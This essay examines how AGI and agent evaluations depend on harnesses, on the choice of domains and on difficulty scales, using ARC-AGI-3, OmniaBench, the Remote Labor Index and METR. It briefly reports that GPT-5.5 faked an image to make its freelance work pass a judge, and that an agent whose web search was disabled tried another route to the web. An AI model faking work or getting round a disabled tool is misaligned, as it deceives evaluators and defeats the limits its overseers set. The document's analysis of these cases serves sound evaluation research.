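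Press coverage of the launch compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW printed this comparison too, and explains that the two scores came from different harnesses. GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%, still a very large improvement.

It is easy to credit a model with a score that also depends on the rest of the agent. By November 20, 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* page listed one ARC-AGI-3 figure per model, with GPT-6 at 99.95% and GPT-5.6 at 7.78%. GPT-6's figure matches its Provider Adapter run, while GPT-5.6's matches its Standard run.

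### GPT-5.6 Sol with two settings changed

OpenAI had already complained about the common harness in July. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders write that they were surprised that a model able to finish a Pokémon game could barely play simple puzzles. They looked through its attempts and found that it spent a long time on each move and made little progress.

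Bigio and Sanders traced much of this to the harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. Sol therefore had to work out the game again each time from a list of past moves and brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. They switched to the setup OpenAI uses in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding agent, where the model keeps its reasoning and older history is compacted instead of dropped. On the 25 public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it used a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates from ARC Prize's records of human play that ARC Prize's average human tester scored 48% on the same scale.

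OpenAI tested its own model and published only the combined effect of the two settings, so outsiders can't tell how much each contributed. But ARC Prize's later tests of Astra also found a gain from the same kind of change, so the general finding is fairly secure.

The settings explain only part of Sol's weakness. With similar memory features, Sol scored 38.3% and Astra 99.9%. They played different sets of games, but the gap is far too wide for that to explain. Astra scores well above Sol with both harnesses, but how far each model is from human performance, which a judgement about AGI depends on, varies with the harness.

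A richer harness doesn't always help. *MNIST-PRO* (2026) tests whether agents can identify images that they see only in part. Its harness let GPT-5.6 Terra, a sibling of Sol, write files and run code. The agent gathered 1.8 times as many observations per image as the model did without the harness, but it was not meaningfully more accurate.

### A common harness or the agent as sold

In March 2026, ARC Prize barred special harnesses from its official leaderboard. Every model got the same five-sentence prompt and no tools, and none scored above 0.5%. *ARC-AGI-3* explains that the benchmark is meant to measure the general intelligence of AI systems, and that a score from a hand-built harness partly measures the intelligence of the people who built it. As an extreme example, ARC Prize released a harness that scores 100% on every public game by replaying moves that people had made. The paper also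 argues that an AGI should not need anyone to prepare it for a new task, and says that human testers solve the games on first contact, with no briefing or external tools.

ARC Prize adds that good general ideas will eventually be reflected in the official scores. For example, outsiders first prompted GPT-3 to write out its reasoning step by step, and OpenAI later built this into a model, o1. On this view, a general harness feature will count toward the official scores once a developer moves it behind the model's API.

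These are good arguments against game-specific strategies, but they don't do much to justify discarding a model's reasoning. Retained reasoning is no more specific to ARC-AGI-3 than the office agent's notes file is to invoices. The comparison with people also supports keeping the reasoning, because a person who has just worked out what a coloured tile does still knows it on the next move. ARC Prize answers that a future AGI should manage with only the notes it chooses to write. That may be a fair prediction, but requiring it makes the test stricter than the one people took.

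A common harness is not necessarily neutral either. The Decoder reports that when ARC Prize defended its standard set-up as the fair way to compare models, people debated whether it had tested OpenAI's models through an older type of interface that lacked features Claude's already had. If so, OpenAI's models were at a disadvantage even though the set-up was nominally the same for every model.

The argument for testing an agent as its maker supplies it is that people will use it that way. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view, so a test that withholds that reasoning measures a setup that nobody has to use. But if agents are tested as supplied, each company chooses its own test conditions, and a difference between two scores may reflect the engineering around the models. The score can also mislead buyers. TNW points out that an assembled system earned Astra's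 99.9%, while the product on sale is a model. A buyer could reproduce the system, because the adapter uses documented features that any developer can switch on, but a careless buyer might leave them off.

*Schema* (2026) compares ARC Prize's basic harness, the companies' own coding harnesses and a purpose-built one, and concludes that frontier models can understand unfamiliar environments but need the right harness to use their knowledge. Its own harness checks whether a revised account of a game's rules still fits everything the agent has recorded. In one trial without the check, a revision made the account better at predicting the current level, but the account's agreement with the recorded history fell from 97.7% to 65.2%. Checking a new theory against old evidence is good practice in any environment, so this part of the harness could be general. But a person had to think of it, and a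 system that needs people to find the right harness for it lacks an ability that AGI would have.

Whether to judge the model or the whole agent depends on the claim. A firm deciding whether to rely on an agent should test that agent with the tools and permissions it will have in use (permissions also affect how much harm it could do). Someone who claims a model is close to AGI has to show it copes without environment-specific help, though it seems fair to let it keep the general memory features its developers trained it to use.

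### One agent in three environments

In experiments that ran until October 10, 2026, Rodionov tested how well an agent can perform without any parts built for a specific environment. His agent consists of Codex, a workspace for files, a small program that sends actions to the environment, and a script that prompts Codex to continue if it stops early. He ran it unchanged on the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games, 106 mazes from a benchmark called AGI Maze, and the 89 practical command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. Each environment came with its own written description.

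He then changed one instruction. The baseline agent's prompt was "Continue working until you have completed your task." The new version told the agent to continue only while it could proceed confidently, and to stop and report if it became unsure. No person reads these reports, and the script replies with a reminder of the goal and a suggestion to reread the description if necessary.

This raised the average score on ARC-AGI-3 by between 1.4 and 7.3 points with both models Rodionov tried, at both effort settings. He had developed the instruction on those games, so the maze results are better evidence that it is general. It raised maze scores in seven of eight comparisons, by up to 5.2 points. On Terminal-Bench, the differences ranged from a loss of 1.5 points to a gain of 2.3, with no pattern. Some of these gains are uncertain because scores vary between runs. With GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum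 effort, the new instruction added 1.4 points on ARC-AGI-3, while three runs of the same agent ranged from 87.3% to 93.2%.

Rodionov also tested two agents with parts written for ARC-AGI-3. One was the stop-and-report agent plus a script that restarts a game after a loss. The other, a fully specialised agent, also files its observations by level and attempt and must keep a written account of how the game works.

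| Model and effort | Baseline | Stop-and-report | Scripted reset added | Specialised agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 27.6% | 34.9% | 45.9% | 53.2% |
| GPT-5.5, xhigh | 50.5% | 52.4% | 61.4% | 71.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, xhigh | 70.8% | 77.3% | 84.6% | 92.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, max | 89.6% | 91.0% | 93.3% | 97.9% |

The specialised agent had no extra rules or solutions. The general agent could have sorted its own files and written its own account of the game, and its description of the environment already told it to restart after a loss and otherwise avoid restarting. Yet having a script handle the restarts closed 34% to 60% of the gap between it and the specialised agent. The general agent had the information and tools but did not use them reliably, and the human help made up for that.

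The gap between the stop-and-report agent and the specialised one shrinks from about 18 points with GPT-5.5 to 7 with Sol at maximum effort. But with Sol, the stop-and-report agent had only 9 points left to gain, and specialisation added about three-quarters of them, so these games may have become too easy to show whether stronger models need specialisation less. The specialised agent also used more computation than the stop-and-report agent, about 4.5 times as much with GPT-5.5 at high effort and 1.5 times as much with Sol at maximum effort, so Rodionov can't say how much of the advantage comes from better organisation and how much from additional thinking.

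His last experiment let the agent practise on seven tutorial mazes, with the map showing, before the scored maze. The agent kept its files and conversation throughout. Practice lowered GPT-5.5's score in all four comparisons, in one case from 66.7% to 58.2%. It raised Sol's score by about two points at xhigh effort. At maximum effort, it slightly lowered the baseline agent's score and slightly raised the other's. A harness that preserves experience therefore doesn't guarantee that the model will use it well. The notes file that helped the office agent might do nothing for another model, or make it worse.

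### How hidden specialisation shows

Developers don't always know that they have specialised an agent. Lehmann and Vahdati had language models write harnesses for ARC-AGI-3 with no human edits. Each model built a harness, saw its results on five games, and revised it twice, without access to another 20 games. Across 27 such attempts, the average score rose by 8.42 points on the five games and by 2.80 on the other 20. Lehmann and Vahdati call the difference, 5.62 points, the harness adaptation gap. Scores on the two sets were about the same before the revisions, so the gap came from tuning the harness to the games the models had seen.

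A gap of this kind is the clearest sign of specialisation, and evaluators can look for it by testing the agent on environments its developers never saw. The two sets must be equally hard, or the evaluators must know which is harder. In March, ARC Prize described its public games as materially easier than its private ones. In its current policy, it describes them as harder than the semi-private set it uses for commercial models, and it expects lower scores on the public games. A ten-point gap would therefore have needed a different interpretation in the autumn than in the spring.

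A harness that helps very unevenly is also suspicious, like the one that took Opus 4.6 to 97.1% on one game and made no difference on another. Evaluators can also read the prompts and code for names, screen layouts or rules that belong to one environment, then remove those parts and see how far the score falls. Logs show problems that the code does not reveal. Rodionov turned off Codex's web search, but the agent still had another route to the web and tried it in 15 of 8,424 runs. He excluded every block of results that contained such an attempt, even if the search failed.

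### Running the test

Before the firm tests its office agent again, it should freeze the code, prompts and tools, and record the model's version and reasoning effort. If a developer fixes something partway through, the firm should start over, because the test would finish with a different agent. The agent may still write its own notes and programs as it works, since that is part of what the firm is testing. The firm should decide in advance whether those files carry over from one task to the next.

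The firm then runs the 100 tasks in two conditions. In the common condition, every agent it is considering gets the same plain harness, with a shell, a browser and a notes file, and nothing written for the firm's own software. In the native condition, each agent runs as its vendor supplies it and as the staff would use it. Each condition needs several runs, because two runs of the same agent can differ by a few points. Lehmann and Vahdati ran one finished harness ten times on the same 20 games and found a standard deviation of about 4 points.

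The report should give both scores alongside a record of human help that lists who wrote each environment-specific part, what they knew about the tasks and how long the work took. Suppose the agent learns two of the ten unfamiliar programs in the common condition and nine in the native one, but the vendor's engineers spent three weeks writing connectors for seven of those nine. The firm may still be happy to buy the agent, but it has evidence of learning for only two of the programs. If it replaces its stock-keeping software next year, it should expect to need the engineers again.

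## Choosing the domains and counting how many the agent covers

Someone has to choose which domains the firm's 100 tasks come from, and that choice can decide the result. In 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 57% of the tasks on one broad test of agents and 6% on another, although both tests were meant to sample real work.

### Where a list of domains can come from

An evaluator who takes domains from an official catalogue of occupations can't quietly drop the ones the agent handles badly, because somebody else wrote the list. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) took more than 6,000 tasks from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in each job, and collected over 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers. They found that AI was improving broadly and continuously, with few sudden jumps in narrow groups of tasks. But they used only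 tasks that a language model can address in text, which excludes most of what a nurse does. Any list of separate tasks also leaves out deciding which one to do first, and unpaid activities such as planning a holiday don't appear in a list of occupations.

An evaluator can also draw domains from software by treating each application or website as one domain, which makes the tests easy to build and run. But this method leaves out work that nobody has written software for. It can also count one skill many times, since an agent that can order from one online shop can probably order from ten.

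A list of cognitive abilities, like the ten that Hendrycks and colleagues use, avoids that kind of repetition, but it doesn't show whether an agent can combine them. Closing a set of accounts requires using reading, arithmetic and memory together for several hours, and an agent could do well on a separate test of each and still lose track halfway through.

The firm could also list what its own staff do for a month. That is the best list for deciding whether to buy the agent, though it would miss the annual audit unless the audit fell in that month. It is poor evidence about AGI because it leaves out every job the firm doesn't do. To assess both, the firm can test the agent on its own list and then add domains drawn at random from an occupational catalogue.

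### OmniaBench

For *OmniaBench*, Shen, Fu and colleagues (2026) compiled an unusually long list of domains for testing agents from app stores, product documents, industry classifications and web searches, then corrected it by hand. The list has 90 broad domains divided into 354 narrow ones, of which 101 are consumer services, 186 are business services and 67 are employees' everyday work.

The agents work in simulated programs written in Python, each with its own records and dozens of tools. A language model wrote the tasks, and people checked them. There are 1,431 tasks, but the published scores come from a harder subset of 644. That subset has 354 conversations, one for each narrow domain, in which a second model plays the user. It also has 200 single requests, 60 selection or scheduling problems, and 30 procedures with branches and loops. Code grades the procedures, and a model grades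 everything else against a checklist that averages about ten items. The agent passes one of these checklist tasks only if it satisfies every item.

Shen and colleagues tested 22 models between June 29 and July 15, 2026. These are the top four.

| Model | All tasks | Business | Consumer | Employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 58.5% | 60.7% | 60.5% | 48.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.1% | 57.6% | 59.1% | 51.9% |
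| GLM-5.2 | 56.8% | 57.3% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 56.5% | 58.2% | 53.0% | 58.5% |

Only 13 tasks separate first place from fourth, so the order at the top means little. Claude Sonnet 5 passed 203 of the 354 conversations (57.3%), each from a different narrow domain. That is a fair estimate of how often the model would succeed at a hard task from a domain chosen at random. The results for single domains are even weaker evidence than the ranking. One attempt at one task is not enough to conclude that the model covers a domain, especially as Shen and colleagues picked the task with the longest chain of tool calls, so the 203 passes should not be reported as 203 domains covered.

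The same caution applies to a comparison of four models on ten of the broad domains. GLM-5.2 came first in shopping and healthcare, Claude Opus 4.7 in productivity and navigation, and Qwen3.7-Max in IT. Shen and colleagues conclude that no model dominates. They may be right, but the 644 tasks average only about seven per broad domain, so chance alone would produce some changes in ranking between domains.

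The way an evaluator divides the tasks also affects how general a model looks. In the table, GLM-5.2's scores in the three settings are within two points of each other. When Shen and colleagues divided the same tasks by form, the model passed 69% of the single requests and 27% of the selection and scheduling problems. A firm that mainly wanted rotas drawn up would learn little from the scores by setting.

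DeepSeek V4 Pro, one of the models under test, also played the user and marked the checklists. To check how much the choice of judge mattered, Shen and colleagues had five models mark the same work. All five agreed on 86.3% of the checklist items. As the researchers point out, judges that agree can still share a bias.

### Two tests of paid work

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. Its tasks are based on the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 per occupation, and OpenAI has published 220 of them. Industry experts grade the results, and OpenAI also offers an automated grader.

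*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI on 240 jobs that freelancers had already done for pay, including animated advertisements, floor plans and jewellery designs. The jobs come from 23 of the 64 categories on the freelance site Upwork, according to the official leaderboard page, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. Half of the jobs took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours. The test leaves out physical work, work whose results take a long time to judge, and anything that involves talking to the client, such as tutoring. Three people compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work.

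The best agent completed 2.5% of the jobs to that standard when the test came out in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the latest results, which are 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Some of this rise probably comes from the harness. Each agent now works with a second agent that criticises each draft, and the spending limit per job has risen from $30 to $50, or $150 for Fable 5.

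The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace the human graders with an AI judge. It tuned the judge on older models until the overall pass rate matched the human one, then applied it to newer models. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, nearly three times the share that human graders passed, though it still ranked the models in roughly the right order. In one job, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom missing from its 3D model, and a judge could catch this only by opening the 3D file. OmniaBench's judge has an easier task because it can read the record of what the agent did, but this result is still a reason to have people check a sample of its marks.

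Scores on GDPval seem to be much higher. The aggregator *LLM Benchmark Watch* lists 84.9% for GPT-5.5, but this figure needs confirmation because the site dates the model's launch to August 2026, a month after Shen and colleagues finished testing it. OpenAI's launch results for Astra don't include GDPval.

If the figure is roughly right, the same model scores about 85% on one test of paid work and 6% on the other. Windfall Trust's *OpenAI and the Center for AI Safety disagree* attributes the difference partly to the instructions. GDPval's tasks come with detailed descriptions and need little background knowledge, whereas real freelance briefs omit a lot. The mix of work must matter too, since the Remote Labor Index includes much video, audio and 3D design. Brand and Burnham (2026), who reviewed the two tests for the research institute Epoch AI in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell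 us?*, argue that even high scores on both would not imply that AI could take over a whole profession, because the tasks are too self-contained.

### Counting domains

Suppose the firm tests a second agent, from a rival vendor, on its twelve kinds of work. The percentages of jobs the agent gets right are 92, 88, 85, 81, 74, 69, 63, 58, 52, 41, 30 and 12. The mean is 62%, but the scores range from 12% to 92%. If the firm counts a domain as covered at 50%, the agent covers nine, but if it requires 80%, the agent covers four. G.4 on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale requires a majority of domains, so the agent would reach it with the 50% threshold but not with the 80% threshold.

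The firm should set the pass mark according to how much harm a failure would do. An agent that finds a suitable venue half the time saves some work, because the manager can see at once when a suggestion is bad, but nobody would let it run the payroll at that success rate.

Suppose the vendor points out that "spreadsheets", where the agent scored 92%, is really four domains: budgets, stock lists, payroll and sales reports. If the agent scores 92% on each, its coverage at the 50% mark rises from 9 of 12 to 12 of 15 and its mean rises from 62% to 68%, even though the agent hasn't changed. If a competitor instead split the domain where the agent scored 12% into four, and the agent scored 12% on each, coverage would fall to 9 of 15 and the mean to 52%.

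There is no correct number of domains, so the firm should fix its list before it sees any scores. It can also weight each domain by the hours its staff spend on it. If spreadsheets take up a tenth of those hours, splitting them into four domains leaves their combined weight at a tenth, and the total score stays the same as long as the agent does equally well on all four. However, the weighted total measures how much of the firm's work the agent can do rather than how many domains it covers. An agent that was good at only the two biggest jobs might score well, so the firm should also report the unweighted count.

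Chance also affects the count. Even with 100 jobs in each domain, a score near 50% is uncertain by about ten points either way. The domains at 58%, 52% and 41% could therefore fall on either side of the line, and the true count could be anywhere from seven to ten. With 20 jobs per domain, the uncertainty is about 22 points, and the firm could be sure of very little about which domains in the middle of the list the agent covers.

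### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

An agent that succeeds on 70% of attempts might look dependable or unreliable, depending on how the evaluator counts repeated attempts. If the attempts are independent, the agent succeeds at least once in three attempts 97% of the time (1 − 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3), which researchers call pass@3. It succeeds on all three only 34% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), which they call pass^3.

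The rival agent covers eleven of the twelve domains if the firm counts each domain where the agent has at least an even chance of succeeding at least once in three tries, but only four if the agent must have at least an even chance of succeeding three times in a row.

Real attempts are rarely independent. An agent with a 70% success rate might succeed every time at seven jobs in ten and always fail the other three, in which case both measures would be 70%. The firm could then give the agent those seven jobs and keep the rest. If the failures are random, the firm has to check all of the agent's work. The average success rate is the same in both cases, so the only way to tell them apart is to run each job several times.

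Shen and colleagues ran two models eight times each. With more runs, the share of tasks that a model had solved at least once kept rising, while the share it had solved every time fell quickly. The overall scores varied little between runs, with standard deviations of 1.1 and 2.7 points. A model's overall score can therefore be stable even when its results on individual tasks are quite inconsistent.

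Counting a single success makes sense when an easy check can pick out the good attempt, as automatic tests often can for a computer program. For a job like emailing suppliers to ask for refunds, the agent has to be right every time, because a sent email can't be taken back.

### GPT-6 Astra on six tests

OpenAI published scores for Astra on a wide range of tests. Six are below, each with the best score OpenAI lists for another company's model.

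| Test | Kind of task | Astra | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very hard mathematics | 97.6% | 87.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | Multiple-choice science questions for experts | 96.0% | 95.3% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a computer | 72.6% | 70.2% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Practical work on a command line | 57.9% | 55.8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Expert questions in many subjects | 57.2% | 65.0% |
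| AutomationBench | Automating business workflows | 41.4% | 31.4% |

OpenAI states in *GPT-6 Astra* that it ran the GPT evaluations in its own research environment or through its API. AutomationBench belongs to Zapier, which sells workflow software. In a post reproduced by eChai Ventures, Zapier's Wade Foster writes that Zapier ran the test and also got 41.4% for Astra. But he gives 28.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while OpenAI's table lists 18.1%, so Astra's improvement over Sol is about half as large on his numbers as on OpenAI's. Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, but Vellum, which sells tools for building AI products, notes that OpenAI funded the test and has exclusive access to part of it.

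The scores in the table don't establish that Astra is better at mathematics than at office work, though it may well be. FrontierMath is a fixed set of problems that the best models have nearly finished, while AutomationBench may simply contain harder workflows. If half of those workflows were replaced with easy ones, Astra's score would rise even though Astra hadn't changed.

New versions of a test show how much the choice of tasks matters. The *GPT-5.5* page on the tracking site gentic.news lists that model at 83.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. The newer GPT-5.6 Sol scored 37.3% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, probably because the tasks had changed rather than because OpenAI's models had become worse at using a command line.

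The scoring rules also differ. OSWorld 2.0 gives partial credit for unfinished tasks, so Astra's score of 72.6% is not the share of tasks it completed. On a multiple-choice test like GPQA, a model gets some answers right by guessing. Competent people don't always score 100% either, since people completed only about 72% of the tasks in the original OSWorld.

Comparing different models on one test is safer than comparing one model's scores across tests. Astra scores almost the same on Terminal-Bench and Humanity's Last Exam, but it is slightly ahead of its best rival on Terminal-Bench and eight points behind on Humanity's Last Exam. OpenAI reports each model's best score at any level of reasoning effort, so the six figures may come from different settings, and a customer using one setting might not get all of them.

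### Human time as a common scale

To compare domains, an evaluator needs a unit that means the same thing in each. One candidate is the time a task takes a skilled person. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. If t is the time a person needs and h is the model's horizon, METR's formula for the chance of success is

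P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h/t)))

where β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. In METR's software tests β averages about 0.6, so each doubling of length cuts the odds of success by a factor of about 1.8. A model with a one-hour horizon would complete 65% of half-hour tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 35% of two-hour tasks.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 14, 2025) measured time horizons on existing tests in several fields. The best models had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more on science questions, mathematics contests and software. Their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter, a few minutes at most, on tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen or a browser. Horizons in both groups were growing at similar rates, with computer use about two years behind. The horizon of Tesla's self-driving system was growing much more slowly,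 doubling roughly every 20 months.

The number of domains an agent covers therefore depends on the length of the test jobs as well as the pass mark. One of those models might have covered software, mathematics and computer use if tested on half-minute jobs, but with half-hour jobs it would not have covered computer use.

These estimates are rough. For many of the tests, METR had only a model's overall score, so it assumed that β was 0.6 and calculated the horizon that would produce that score. Many of the human times are also estimates. The tests cover few kinds of work, and METR points out that they include very little management or nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

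METR (2026) has since re-estimated its software figures with a new set of tasks and found the same long-run doubling time, 196 days. In a note, METR (2026) estimates the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. But METR's running record of results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, still draws mainly on software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR expects horizons across all paid work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

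The 2025 figures for computer use are probably out of date. The original OSWorld paper attributed 75% of failures to inaccurate mouse clicks, and models now click far more accurately. On ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of finding the right spot on a screen, OpenAI reports 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 92.7% for Astra. Computer use still may not have caught up with software, since software horizons have grown too.

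There is also new evidence against using time as a common scale. The formula assumes that longer tasks are harder for AI, but METR had already found that this fails for questions about videos, where the video's length makes little difference. The Center for AI Safety tested the assumption on the Remote Labor Index and found that success did not fall as jobs got longer, and if anything rose slightly. Current models can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but they can't transcribe music that a skilled musician would write down quickly. Human time may still be a good measure of difficulty within software, but a firm that used it to match music jobs with programming jobs would be matching tasks that differ greatly in difficulty for the agent.

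## Measuring how evenly an agent performs and whether one domain predicts another

Suppose two agents each complete half of a firm's test jobs. Agent A does all the easy jobs and none of the hard ones, while Agent B fails easy jobs as often as hard ones. They have the same average score and could cover the same number of domains, but the firm could trust Agent A with easy jobs and would have to check everything Agent B did.

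### Success plotted against difficulty

*General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) introduces a measure of this difference. An evaluator gives every task a difficulty, h, and plots the agent's success rate at each difficulty, ψ(h). The resulting agent characteristic curve usually starts high for easy tasks and falls towards zero as difficulty increases.

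The area under the curve is the agent's capability:

capability = ∫ψ(h) dh

An agent that always succeeds up to difficulty 5 and never beyond it has a capability of 5. Adding more hard tasks to a test would lower the agent's average score but not its capability, because the success rate at each difficulty stays the same.

The other quantity, spread, shows how far the curve is from a single clean drop. One way to derive it is to imagine that the agent has a breaking point, the difficulty at which it begins to fail, and that this point varies from task to task. The agent succeeds at difficulty h when its breaking point is higher than h. So ψ(h) is the probability that the breaking point is above h, and 1 − ψ(h) is the probability that it is at h or below. The average breaking point is then ∫ψ(h) dh, which is the capability, and the average of its square is 2∫hψ(h) dh. Variance is the average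 square minus the square of the average, so

spread² = 2∫hψ(h) dh − (∫ψ(h) dh)²

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues give this formula too, though they derive it differently. Spread is the standard deviation of the breaking point, and they define generality as 1 divided by spread.

The four agents below all have a capability of 5 on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Agent | Success rate | 2∫hψ(h) dh | Spread |
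|---|---|---|---|
| Clean drop | 100% up to difficulty 5, then 0% | 25.0 | 0 |
| Straight decline | Falls steadily from 100% at 0 to 0% at 10 | 33.3 | 2.9 |
| Flat | 50% at every difficulty | 50.0 | 5.0 |
| Reversed | 0% up to difficulty 5, then 100% | 75.0 | 7.1 |

Agent A has the clean drop and Agent B has the flat curve. The reversed agent gets better as tasks get harder, so it has no meaningful breaking point, but the formula still works and gives it the largest spread possible at that capability.

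Spread is in the same units as difficulty, so Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also use a normalised generality that runs from −1 for the reversed agent, through 0 for the flat one, to 1 for a clean drop. Their printed formula requires the square root of a negative number for any agent better than the flat one. If one takes the root of the absolute value and then restores the sign, the straight decline scores about 0.82.

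The main attraction of these formulas is that they don't require anyone to define or count domains, which is hard to do. An agent that is weak in a domain will fail that domain's easy tasks, which lowers the left side of its curve. Suppose half of the test jobs at every difficulty involve spreadsheets and half involve scheduling, and the agent always succeeds up to difficulty 8 on spreadsheets and up to 4 on scheduling. Its breaking point is 8 half the time and 4 the other half, which gives a capability of 6 and a spread of 2, half the gap between the domains.

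The measured spread still depends on the mix of tasks. If spreadsheets make up 90% of the jobs, the same agent's spread falls to 1.2, which makes the agent look considerably more general. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues wanted a definition that does not depend on how many tasks come from each domain, but their measure only partly achieves this, because an evaluator who doesn't name the domains still has to sample them fairly.

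A flat curve is also ambiguous, because it can come from uneven performance across domains or from unreliability in all of them. If spreadsheet and scheduling jobs are equally common, an agent that does every spreadsheet job and no scheduling job has the same curve as one that fails half of all jobs at random. Repeated runs or a separate curve for each domain would tell the two agents apart.

### People, rats and programs

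Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied the measure to people, animals and AI systems in 13 comparisons. In one, 496 people each attempted 23 mazes of varying size and density. Their normalised generality averaged only 0.31, and about 13% of them did worse on the easier mazes than on the harder ones, perhaps because they used strategies that worked only on certain layouts.

On a test that asks for missing letters in a series, two computer programs built around arithmetic progressions reached high capability but were less general than most of the 48 people tested. The programs solved some difficult series of the kind they were built for but failed simple ones that followed other patterns. In an image test, people, macaques and six neural networks had to recognise distorted pictures. People had the highest generality. On the easiest pictures, people and macaques always scored above 60%, but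 none of the networks did.

On a benchmark of small learning environments, simple learning programs were about as capable as people but had higher generality.

Ten rats had to tell a new scent from ones they had already smelled, with up to 72 scents to remember. The number of scents barely predicted whether a rat would succeed, so the rats' measured generality was low. Rats may be erratic, or the number of scents may be a poor measure of how hard the task is for them. Low generality alone isn't enough to tell whether an agent is erratic or the difficulty scale is bad.

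The comparisons also tested whether agents become more specialised as they become more capable. Only one of the 13 found a clear negative correlation between capability and generality (−0.32), and in most the correlation was near zero or positive. The AI systems dated from 2021 or earlier, so the result is only weak evidence about current agents, but it counts against the idea that greater capability has to mean less generality.

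### Replacing "intelligence" with generality

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, want evaluators to ask how general a model is instead of how intelligent it is. They argue that tests of intelligence rest on three assumptions: generality (a system should do many tasks), stability (some fixed set of tasks represents intelligence) and realism (a real property inside the system explains its success). They would keep only generality.

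Part of their evidence is that models rank differently on ARC Prize's puzzles and on LMArena, a site where people vote for the answers they prefer. They also describe three engineers who each build a robot for handball, badminton and polo. One assumes that handball and badminton are the sports that matter, and her robot can't play polo. Another looks for a single "athletic intelligence" and finds that no such quantity meets the sports' conflicting demands. The third engineer succeeds by improving the average across all three sports.

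The example is less persuasive than it looks, because the successful engineer was allowed to practise polo. If somebody entered her robot in a fourth sport, she would be in the same position as the colleague who left polo out.

The paper has a better argument. Two systems can have the same average while one fails only trivial tasks and the other only the hardest, so an evaluator has to look at the shape of the curve. This is hard to dispute, although it also undermines Dhar and colleagues' own first definition of generality, which is average performance across tasks. Later they switch to the inverse of spread, with this formula:

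S² = ∫(h − h̄)²ψ(h) dh

Here h̄ is the average difficulty of the tasks on which the agent succeeds. Dhar and colleagues attribute the approach to Hernández-Orallo and colleagues but use a different formula. For an agent that always succeeds up to difficulty D and never beyond it, h̄ is D/2 and S² is D³/12, so the spread grows as the agent improves.

| Agent | Spread, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues | Spread, Dhar and colleagues |
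|---|---|---|
| Succeeds up to difficulty 5 | 0 | 3.2 |
| Succeeds up to difficulty 8 | 0 | 6.5 |
| Fails up to 5, then succeeds from 5 to 10 | 7.1 | 3.2 |

The agent that reaches 8 can do everything the agent that reaches 5 can do, and more, yet the printed formula rates it about half as general. The formula also gives an agent that fails every easy task the same generality as one that completes them all. This is because it measures how tightly an agent's successes cluster, wherever they are on the scale. Dhar and colleagues could fix this by using the 2021 formula, and their case for looking at the whole curve would still hold.

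### Who sets the difficulty scale

Both formulas require a number for the difficulty of every task. An evaluator can base it on a feature of the task, such as the size of a maze, or on results, counting a task as hard if most test-takers fail it. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues prefer features of the task. If difficulty depends on results, someone could add many copies of an odd specialist to the group being tested and make the ordinary agents look odd.

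Measuring difficulty from features of the task also involves a choice of scale. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues rated 419 programs that sort iris flowers into species. They first measured a flower's difficulty as the share of its ten most similar flowers that belong to another species, then as the number of conditions a decision tree needs to classify it. Changing the scale changed which program was rated the most general. It also moved the correlation between capability and generality from −0.32 to 0.11, so the one clear case of capable agents being more specialised depended on the choice of scale.

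Human difficulty is the natural scale for judging AGI, since most definitions compare AI with people. On that scale, language models have a jagged profile. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) point out in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* that models can solve very hard college-level mathematics problems yet struggle with some basic arithmetic. If an evaluator defined difficulty by what language models fail at, that arithmetic would count as hard, and much of the jaggedness would disappear from the profile without any change in the models.

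But human difficulty is a poor guide to why a machine fails. People find long sums hard partly because they can hold only a few numbers in mind, which is hardly a problem for a program that can read its own notes. A model may struggle with a short, simple task because nothing like it appeared in its training data. Zhou and colleagues think that some concepts from human psychology, including working memory and processing speed, are not very informative when applied to AI. (The ten-ability definition of AGI awards points for both.)

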